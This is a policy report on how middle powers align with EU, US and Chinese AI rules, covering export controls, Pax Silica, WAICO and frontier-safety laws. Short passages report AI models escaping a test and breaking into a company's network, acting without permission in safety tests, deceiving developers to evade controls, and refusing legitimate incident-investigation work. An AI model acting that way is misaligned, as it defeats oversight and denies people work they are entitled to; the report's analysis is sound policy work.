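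By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed. If the code does set a global baseline, it therefore covers most of the strongest American models but not the Chinese models that anybody can download, which appeal to poorer countries because they are cheap to run.

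Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Meta does not build separate AI models for different countries (Computer Weekly, *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). Microsoft's witness complained about fragmented rules at the same hearing. Both companies were arguing for harmonised regulation, so they had reason to stress the difficulty of adapting to different national rules, but the statement about Meta's models fits what both Christoph and Iradukunda assume.

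However, a company that builds a single model doesn't have to make it meet EU rules. Meta has also responded to those rules by excluding people and companies based in the EU from its 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images.

The best evidence on how often AI companies delay or withhold models from the EU comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays to the strongest model of the time were rare in the EU and never occurred in the UK. The web version of Claude 3 Opus was unavailable in the EU for 71 days while the model ranked first, although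 European developers could build on it from the day of its American release.

GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its limits on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Euronews (2026) reports that companies cite the Act, along with data protection and the Digital Markets Act, when they launch late in Europe, but companies that lobby against a law have an incentive to blame it. Still, the study can't rule out that the Act caused delays, because its data include only ten months in which the duties for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

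Britain had fewer delays than the EU although its data protection law is broadly similar. GovAI attributes the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A middle power that copies an EU law won't necessarily have the same delays, because they depend a good deal on how its regulator behaves. A small country that enforced the same law as strictly as the EU could do worse than the EU, because developers give up less revenue by skipping a small market.

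Delays are also becoming less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market, though they offered some models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access.

The American export ban of June 2026 is a rare example of a rule that a company could not apply to only one group of users. According to *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had no way to separate American citizens from everyone else, so it blocked public access worldwide. The EU's rules depend on where a product is sold or used rather than on the user's nationality. Location is much easier to check, so companies can confine EU rules to Europe more easily than Anthropic could confine the ban to foreigners.

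### A worked example of the cost of copying

Exporters to the EU must meet the AI Act whether or not their home country copies it. Copying it therefore saves them only the extra cost of complying with different rules at home, and it imposes the Act's compliance costs on companies that never export. The example below compares these two effects using invented figures.

Suppose a country has X = 200 AI companies that sell in the EU and D = 1,000 that sell only at home. Meeting the EU's rules costs e = £200,000 per company, and meeting the country's own, lighter rules costs h = £80,000 per company. Complying with the EU's rules saves a company s = £30,000 of the cost of complying at home, so an exporter pays h − s = £50,000 on top of its EU costs.

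If the country now replaces its own rules with a copy of the EU's, one set of work satisfies both. Each exporter saves £50,000, and each domestic company pays e − h = £120,000 more. The change in total business costs, counting a saving as positive, is:

X(h − s) − D(e − h) = 200 × £50,000 − 1,000 × £120,000 = £10 million − £120 million = −£110 million

Businesses overall are £110 million worse off. To break even, the country would need (e − h) ÷ (h − s) = 2.4 exporters for every domestic company, or 2,400 exporters instead of 200.

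The result depends on the home rules. If complying with them already cost £150,000, and only £30,000 of that also counted towards EU compliance, the break-even ratio would fall to about 0.4, because exporters would save more and domestic companies would have less to add. Copying is therefore most attractive to a country whose rules are expensive to follow and overlap little with the EU's. Small differences in definitions can keep the overlap low. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, adds two further conditions, so a developer has to work out separately whether each law applies.

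Recognition cuts exporters' EU costs. If the EU agrees to accept tests from the country's own certification bodies, and this saves each exporter r = £50,000, the formula becomes X(h − s + r) − D(e − h) and the loss shrinks to £100 million. Even if recognition removed the whole £200,000, copying would still cost businesses £70 million, because the savings go to 200 companies and the extra costs fall on 1,000.

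A government can also help exporters without copying EU rules. It can negotiate recognition of testing alone, as Japan did with the EU for radios, or accept proof of EU compliance in place of its own requirements, as Britain does with the CE mark.

| Policy | Exporters | Domestic companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the EU's rules | Save £10 million | Pay £120 million more | £110 million worse |
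| Copy them and win recognition of home testing | Save £20 million | Pay £120 million more | £100 million worse |
| Keep home rules and win recognition of home testing | Save £10 million | No change | £10 million better |
| Keep home rules but accept EU compliance instead | Save £10 million | No change | £10 million better |
| Start with no rules and copy the EU's | No change | Pay £200 million more | £200 million worse |

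The last row describes a country that has no AI rules of its own, so h and s are both zero. Its exporters pay £200,000 each both before and after the change, so copying saves them nothing. This weakens the argument of governments that present an AI law as a service to their exporters.

The example overstates the cost of copying the AI Act in one respect. Most of the Act's duties fall on high-risk systems, so D should include only the domestic companies whose products would come under those duties, which may be a small share of the industry in many countries. Some of those companies might also begin to export once they had paid to comply. But £200,000 may be harder for a small domestic company to bear than for a large exporter, and some would close or stop offering the product.

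None of these figures includes safety. If the EU's rules prevent harm that the home rules would have allowed, that benefit offsets some or all of the cost of copying them. In the first row, it would have to be worth at least £110 million to the public, or £110,000 for each domestic company, for copying to be worthwhile. Where exporters already sell their EU version at home, copying adds protection only through the domestic companies' products. If exporters sell a weaker version at home, copying improves that too. The formula also leaves out the cost of a regulator to enforce the rules.

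### What the EU has left to offer

Any company that meets the AI Act can already sell in the EU, so the remaining benefits the EU can offer an aligned state are cheaper proof of compliance, information and some use of the EU's power over developers.

Companies could prove compliance more cheaply if the EU recognised tests done in their home countries. For now that requires a treaty under Article 39, and it does little for companies that assess their own software. Christoph's *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (2026) proposes a less formal arrangement for frontier models. Developers would attach a standard summary to each safety report they send to the AI Office, listing the version tested, the evaluators' access, the methods and statistics used, and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the tests met its own threshold without ordering new ones. The two sides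 would need to agree only on what a report must contain, not on safety standards or on recognising each other's decisions.

Christoph admits several obstacles. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and test methods change faster than anyone can standardise them. A country that hopes to build an AI industry may prefer its own tests, even if they cost more, because its experts learn by running them. The proposal also works only if developers share the reports with other governments or the AI Office is allowed to pass them on.

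Iradukunda suggests that a state could keep its own database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the types of harm in the EU code, and share it with the AI Office. The office can demand information from developers, test their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, which few middle powers could do alone. A correction to the model itself would probably reach the state that reported the problem, but a withdrawal would not help its people because it would apply only in the EU. Iradukunda also expects the better-resourced partner to set the agenda and the methods.

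The EU could make either arrangement with a country that has not copied the AI Act. A partner with good incident records and staff who can read a test report would be more useful to the AI Office than one that has copied the Act but has nobody to enforce it.

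## What Washington and Beijing ask of their partners

The EU influences AI rules abroad by controlling entry to a large market. The United States and China control things that other countries need to use AI, such as chips, models and critical minerals. Neither has a procedure for recognising a foreign AI law, so a government cannot earn better treatment by matching American or Chinese rules. Washington attaches conditions to tariffs, exports and membership of a coalition. Beijing offers cheap models and a seat in a new international organisation, and has so far asked for little in writing.

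### Tariffs against digital rules

In July 2025 President Trump threatened the EU with 30 percent tariffs if the two sides did not reach a trade agreement by 1 August. In *The EU must keep digital policy off the table*, Meyers (2025) writes that Trump appeared to want Europe to end taxes on digital services, repeal the Digital Markets Act, and weaken the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online safety. Rules meant to protect the public from unsafe AI had become part of the bargaining in a dispute mostly about goods.

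Canada conceded one of these points when it withdrew its digital services tax to restart trade talks, but Trump then threatened it with higher tariffs. Meyers concludes from this, and from how little Britain gained from its own gestures, that concessions on digital policy bring few benefits. His evidence covers only a few months, and he was urging the EU to hold firm. The EU did keep enforcing its platform rules, fining Google a year later. It also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the lack of technical standards is enough to explain that delay without American pressure. A country with a smaller market has less to retaliate with and might find it harder to hold out.

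Washington has also written digital conditions into trade agreements, including those it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Malaysia promised to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. The promise does not give American officials a veto, but it gives them early notice and a chance to object while Malaysia is still negotiating with Brussels or Beijing. The EU also limits what recognised countries may do with third countries, but only to protect personal data that came from the EU.

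### Control over chips and models

The Commerce Department decides which countries can buy the most advanced American chips, and on what terms. Its rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before launching its first national supercomputer, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The rules affect close allies too. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this leaves the project subject to American jurisdiction, even if its data and engineers are Japanese.

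The department can use the same licensing power as a reward. Under the American AI Exports Program, companies apply to sell packages of American technology abroad, from chips to finished applications. Approved packages may receive federal financing, diplomatic support and faster review of export licences, according to the International Trade Administration, the agency that promotes American exports. A foreign government that buys a package may get its chips sooner, but it becomes more dependent on American suppliers.

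In June 2026 the department used export controls on AI models themselves. Five Democratic senators set out the sequence in a letter to the administration, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August:

- On 12 June the department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign employees inside the United States and took effect immediately.
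- Within hours Anthropic, unable to check nationality, switched off both models worldwide.
- The department and the company then negotiated in private. On 26 June Mythos 5 returned for a defined group of trusted partners.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and public access resumed the next day.

The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. According to the senators' letter, the concern was later described as a narrow finding of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safety limits. On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The senators mention no formal order in that case, so foreign users may lose access to a model without any legal act that they or their governments could challenge.

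Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the American coalition on AI supply chains, defended the policy while the two Anthropic models were still unavailable. The National (2026) quotes him as saying that Washington managed releases carefully so that "friends and partners" would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". His argument has some merit, because a model that helps criminals break into computer networks threatens hospitals in Canada as much as those in Ohio, and few other governments have the means to examine such a model before its release. But the directive gave partners no notice, and it cut off users in Tokyo in the same way as users in Moscow.

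The senators accept that the security concern may have been real. They object to the secrecy and the lack of standards, and warn that companies and governments will turn to Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable overnight. They note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though this reflects what investors expected rather than what customers did. Their other example is more relevant. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network, and that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because leading American models refused too much of the work.

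### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Lithuanian government has published, is the founding text of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain coalition. It is about a page and a half long and not legally binding. The signatories share a "vision" of economic partnership that extends from mining and energy to chips and frontier models. They intend to act together against dumping and overcapacity, which are standard American complaints about China, though the text does not name it. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on protecting sensitive technology, and plan to tighten the security of foreign investment.

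In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, when both Anthropic models were still switched off for its citizens. The declaration gave the EU no commitments it could enforce. It has no membership test, budget, court or expulsion procedure, and it does not call for changes to domestic AI law.

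Ten partners joined Pax Silica at the June summit, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*: the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24, and Italy became the 25th at the end of July. France had at first opposed the EU's participation. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said the EU joined because it needed secure silicon supplies and hoped to bring new business to European companies.

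Helberg presents Pax Silica as a flexible partnership, a "two-way street" whose members help set its priorities. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) lists projects he named in June, including a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics system in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few other tangible results and warns that partners will lose interest without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a less generous view of Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could cut others off from parts of the chip supply chain. Carnegie also sees the coalition as a way to promote American technology abroad. These accounts are compatible, since a coalition can sell American products, protect its members from Chinese pressure and still have delivered little in its first year.

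The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate text at the summit, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement, which Japan's foreign ministry has published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and support policies that advance innovation and investment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is softer than that. The statement also refers to "secure and trusted" AI, so a government that made developers test their models could argue that it was keeping its word. But American negotiators could quote the statement to a signatory that proposed a demanding AI law.

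### The letter that Washington has not sent

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, which the Taipei Times also covered, officials write that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that its signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways", and doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to build a rival one.

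The draft letter is undated, and the State Department declined to discuss it. On 9 November Allen Alekeyev wrote in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) that officials had not sent the letter and could still change its wording. The draft shows that some officials want exclusive membership, but this is not yet American policy.

Brookings notes that the draft is broad. The draft does not mention China, so its ban on "duplicative" initiatives could also cover a project among Japan, South Korea and European countries to build their own AI capacity. Washington would also be adding this condition after the other countries had signed a non-binding text that does not mention exclusivity. The stated penalty is exclusion from the coalition, but most members would lose little because the coalition has produced few benefits. The threat would be far more serious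 if Washington tied it to chip licences or access to models, but Reuters reported no such link.

In November Washington found another way to separate its closer partners from the rest, by signing the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. According to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*, the signatories want a joint list of the technologies and supply chains behind AI that need more protection, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Kazakhstan was not among the first ten signatories.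 If the real cooperation on sensitive technology moves into this smaller group, Washington will not need to expel anyone from the larger one to limit their access to it.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the group behind the new declaration an "exclusive small circle" and accuses it of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

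### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, which will be based in Shanghai. According to a summary by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation will uphold the United Nations Charter, work through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The summary lists no duty to change domestic AI law or to stay out of other groups.

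Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement in November, the first approval by any of the 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that preparations for full operation are continuing. Nobody can yet say what WAICO will ask of its members in practice, or whether China, as host, will dominate it.

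Beijing attaches the principle of "digital sovereignty" to the organisation. In a paper submitted to a United Nations meeting in July, China argues that every country may "independently choose" its path in developing digital technology and should respect the choices of others. This appeals to a government that Washington has just pressed to drop a digital tax. The principle also protects China's controls on the internet and AI from foreign criticism. It does not improve safety by itself, since a country with no AI rules can claim to be exercising its sovereignty.

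Washington claims to offer sovereignty as well. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House rejects global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which it expects countries to build with American technology. Each power therefore tells smaller countries that adopting its suppliers' products will make them more independent.

China's most useful offer to poorer countries may be its open-weight models. The developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to its chief executive, cited in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download a model many times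 and another may use a single copy for years. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and no American official could switch it off as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

A country that relies on these models also needs new versions and security fixes, and Reuters reports that Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some leading models. The country still needs chips, which in Kazakhstan's national supercomputers are American. The five senators warn that Chinese models may also carry risks of censorship and espionage. They have an interest in promoting American products, but their concern about censorship is reasonable because Chinese rules make providers responsible for what their systems produce in China. An expert team can test an open-weight model for such problems and retrain it, which it cannot do with a model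 that stays on the developer's servers. However, many of the countries Beijing is courting have few people who can do that work.

China can also apply harder pressure. It has used its near-monopoly of some critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war with the United States. Rui Ma, a technology analyst quoted by The Next Web, contrasts an American side that weaponises supply chains with another that promotes open technology. The contrast holds for AI models, where China has been more generous, but Beijing has been as willing as Washington to weaponise its mineral supplies.

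### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It is the only country known to have done both. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference and told the audience that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

Kazakhstan needs both American and Chinese suppliers but relies more on the American ones. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the government plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 more processors at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. Teachers across the country have access to generative AI through OpenAI licences. RUSI notes that the country's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on weights that Meta published. Another national model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI.

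In exchange, Kazakhstan offers raw materials and a position on trade routes between Asia and Europe. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A mining group also plans to produce gallium, a metal used in chips, for Japan's Mitsubishi. These supplies give Washington a reason to keep Kazakhstan in its coalition, and the draft letter would put them at risk.

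The Times of Central Asia argues that whether Kazakhstan's two memberships conflict depends on what it has promised through WAICO and how it carries out those promises. The published terms do not force Kazakhstan to choose. Pax Silica's text concerns trusted supply chains, and WAICO has barely begun work. A dispute is more likely over a particular project. If a Chinese company helped run a data centre full of American chips, for example, American officials could object that Kazakhstan was failing to protect sensitive technology.

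According to Alekeyev, who sympathises with the Kazakh government's strategy, it offers Washington a platform for promoting the voluntary safety rules that six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House in September. It offers Beijing an active member for its new organisation. Kazakhstan also has to deal with the American companies directly, because they own most of the popular AI systems and its AI law, in force since January, requires owners to label synthetic content.

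By early November Kazakhstan was still working with both powers and had not commented publicly on the draft letter. Other middle powers may find its approach hard to copy, because few sell a fuel that American power stations need. Even Kazakhstan has less immediate leverage than the United States. A cut in uranium deliveries would take time to hurt the United States, since power stations can draw on stocks and other suppliers. But a delayed chip licence would hold up the data centre complex at once, because nobody else can supply the processors it was designed for.

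### How this leverage compares with the EU's

The EU controls what foreign companies can sell to Europeans. The United States can also take away something that foreigners already use. The differences between the three powers affect how a government should prepare.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners stand to lose | Easier sales to a large market | Chips, leading models, low tariffs | Critical minerals, new versions of cheap models |
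| Speed of the clearest case | About seven weeks from draft to repeal, for five countries' credit-rating rules | Hours, for two Anthropic models | Immediate for exports that Beijing stops, but none for models already downloaded |
| Warning and reasons | Usually a published draft and a reasoned decision | No notice and an undisclosed concern in June | No procedure that outsiders can rely on |
| Legal limits | The powers in each EU law and review by the Court of Justice | American statutes, which gave foreign users no practical remedy in June | Few that a foreign government could invoke |
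| Who feels it first | Exporters in one industry | Every user of the model, or a whole project that needs chips | Manufacturers that need the minerals |

The EU is more predictable but not always fair, as in the dispute over Swiss exchanges. Still, the Swiss knew the date in advance and used the time to prepare their countermeasure. London's trading platforms had years to set up in Amsterdam. Anthropic's foreign customers had a few hours, and the first published explanation omitted what was wrong with the models. Good relations with Washington are no protection in that situation.

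The American measures have been much shorter, however. The June suspension ended after 18 days, whereas Switzerland is still asking for the recognition it lost in 2019. One reason may be that the suspension also hurt the United States. Anthropic lost both its American and foreign customers for those models, and competitors in China gained a selling point. When the EU refuses to recognise British share-trading platforms, most of the harm falls on London and some European cities gain business, so the EU can keep this up for years. Washington's control over models is quicker and more frightening, but using it often would drive away the customers on whom its influence depends.

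A middle power can prepare for a short suspension. Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback and making sure important systems can switch suppliers. A hospital or tax office that has tested a substitute could probably manage for 18 days, though with a weaker model. Chips are harder to replace. Brookings proposes that allied countries jointly buy and maintain reserves of advanced processors, and that they support factories in Japan and South Korea, but concedes that none of this would close the gap in computing power at the frontier.

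## What alignment does for AI safety

Governments mostly align their AI rules to help exporters, keep data flowing or secure a supply of chips. Whether this also makes people safer depends first on which dangers the rules cover. AI safety specialists worry most about models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. They also worry about loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct it. Few of the three blocs' rules address these severe risks.

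### Rules about uses and rules about models

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a product is for. A company can meet all of them for its hiring software without anyone checking whether the underlying model would help a user culture a dangerous virus.

Article 55 deals directly with severe risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

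In the sample that Schwab and colleagues examined, jurisdictions that borrow from the EU AI Act have mostly taken its high-risk category, and none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. A country can therefore align with much of the Act and still have no rule on severe risk.

Article 55 gives few details, but the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides them. A signatory sends the AI Office a framework that explains how it assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. Before it releases a model in the EU, it also sends a report explaining why that model's remaining risks are acceptable. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with a model before release and, where security allows, access to a version without the usual safeguards.

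The Act lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the presumption of compliance for those who follow harmonised standards, and none exists for general-purpose models. This wording supports Schwab and colleagues, who disagree with CSET's claim that signing the Code brings the presumption. A country that copied Article 55 without the Code would have four broad duties and no agreed way to tell whether a developer had met them.

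### The EU's duties beside California's and New York's

The closest American equivalents are state laws. The table draws on a comparison by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, and on *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations; the AI Office can add smaller models and exempt larger ones | Developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California |
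| Risks | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that AI commits by itself, where they could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Risk assessment | Act requires it; signatories send a full report to the AI Office before release | Developers publish a summary by the time of release and send the state quarterly summaries on internal use | As in California, with a more detailed framework |
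| Outside testing | Optional under the Act; the Code requires it, with exceptions | Optional; developers disclose how far they used it | As in California |
| Incident reports | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Similar to California's |
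| Power over a release | AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None beyond fines | None beyond fines in the final text |

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. All of them would come under the EU's strictest duties.

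The EU's fines can also be much larger than California's. By the formula in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU up to €300 million. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million for each violation. However, California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework.

No regulator in the table has to approve a model before release. The European Commission says the EU AI Office will start with technical talks and use its formal powers when talks are insufficient. Under those powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office first demands documents and, if they are not enough, evaluates the model itself. According to the LessWrong forum post *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, New York's legislature originally passed a bill that let the attorney general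 block a model, but later amendments brought the act close to California's. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

Outside testing has had a similar history. According to CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory third-party checks to SB 53 and then removed them, and New York's removed them from the RAISE Act. Illinois kept a yearly audit in SB 315, but METR points out that the auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The Code goes further and calls for independent evaluators for each new frontier model, though developers can skip them if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find qualified evaluators.

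### Where one set of work serves both

Developers can reuse much of the work behind a California filing to comply with EU rules, although the filing itself does not count as compliance there. CSIS found the same four measures in almost every frontier AI law or code it compared: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. For example, a developer that has tested whether its model could help with biological weapons can use the results in the EU, California and New York. The main difference in the paperwork is who sees it. California requires publication, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report to the AI Office, with a public summary only where one is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

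The Code and SB 53 do not cover all the same harms. If a model could manipulate millions of voters, the Code would require its developer to assess that risk, but SB 53 would not. SB 53 covers theft and extortion by AI acting alone, which the Code does not list separately.

Incident rules diverge more sharply. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, a developer that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, according to the definition in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU duty has a weak legal basis. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than models, and that the Commission filled the gap with non-binding guidelines.

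The EU has a reporting gap when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. California requires developers to report such deception within 15 days, and New York will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), it is the only reporting trigger in California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act that does not depend on confirmed harm. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would usually learn of such a near miss only if the developer concluded that its case for the model's safety had been seriously undermined.

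In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each described AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems or people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A government that copied only the AI Act's definition of an incident would probably not hear about early warnings like these until somebody was harmed.

### China's binding rules concern content

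China's binding rules for generative AI concentrate on the content that services provide to the public. They do not set a limit on training compute or require tests of whether a model can help with weapons in the way the EU Code does. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It lists loss of human control and misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks, but it is guidance and carries no fines.

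*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts only the EU and California as requiring AI-specific incident reports by May 2026. This count excludes China, but it also misses narrower duties, such as one that Brazil places on its courts. A middle power that modelled its law on China's would gain control over content and labelling, but little protection against severe risk. No regulator could withdraw a Chinese open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

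### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues studied how much of this appears in middle powers' own rules. They covered the EU; the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in the rest of Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute databases, official gazettes and regulators' websites. They read the original texts and recorded each relevant provision in four areas.

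The researchers also recorded absences. They entered a "confirmed absence" if a completed search found nothing in an area and an outside expert who saw the results could not name a missing text. If they could not complete the search, they marked the area as uncertain. This distinguishes countries with no rule from countries that nobody has checked. The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and 205 confirmed absences.

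| Area | What counted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess dangers to a whole sector or to society | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions; fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation | A duty to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions, six of them in binding law; 90 involve self-assessment |
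| Prohibitions | Bans on a use, capability or outcome, and duties to watch for breaches | 127 bans, of which 90 concern uses and 24 concern capabilities; 56 percent do not say who would detect a breach |
| Incident reporting | A duty to notify somebody after serious harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own; three provisions state both a deadline and a penalty |

Eighty-five of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of these. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, or fifteen if regional rules such as those of New South Wales are excluded. Coverage is thinnest in the most dangerous areas. The provisions include a single ban related to CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

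Their best-known finding, that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, needs a qualification. Their detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty that applies to model developers. But Korea's law doesn't name any catastrophic risk, so the finding still holds for tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks.

The dataset has other limits. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their spread, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. They based their four areas partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they might under a different framework. They excluded defence and national security, where some of the strictest controls on dangerous capabilities may be, and their definition of incident reporting leaves out duties to report near misses. Language models helped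 extract 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked each one.

Judging AI rules by their legal form can also mislead. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding AI rules understates the pressure on suppliers. Legal form can overstate pressure too, because a binding duty with no staff to enforce it counts the same as one that a regulator applies every week.

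### Relying on a larger regulator's evidence

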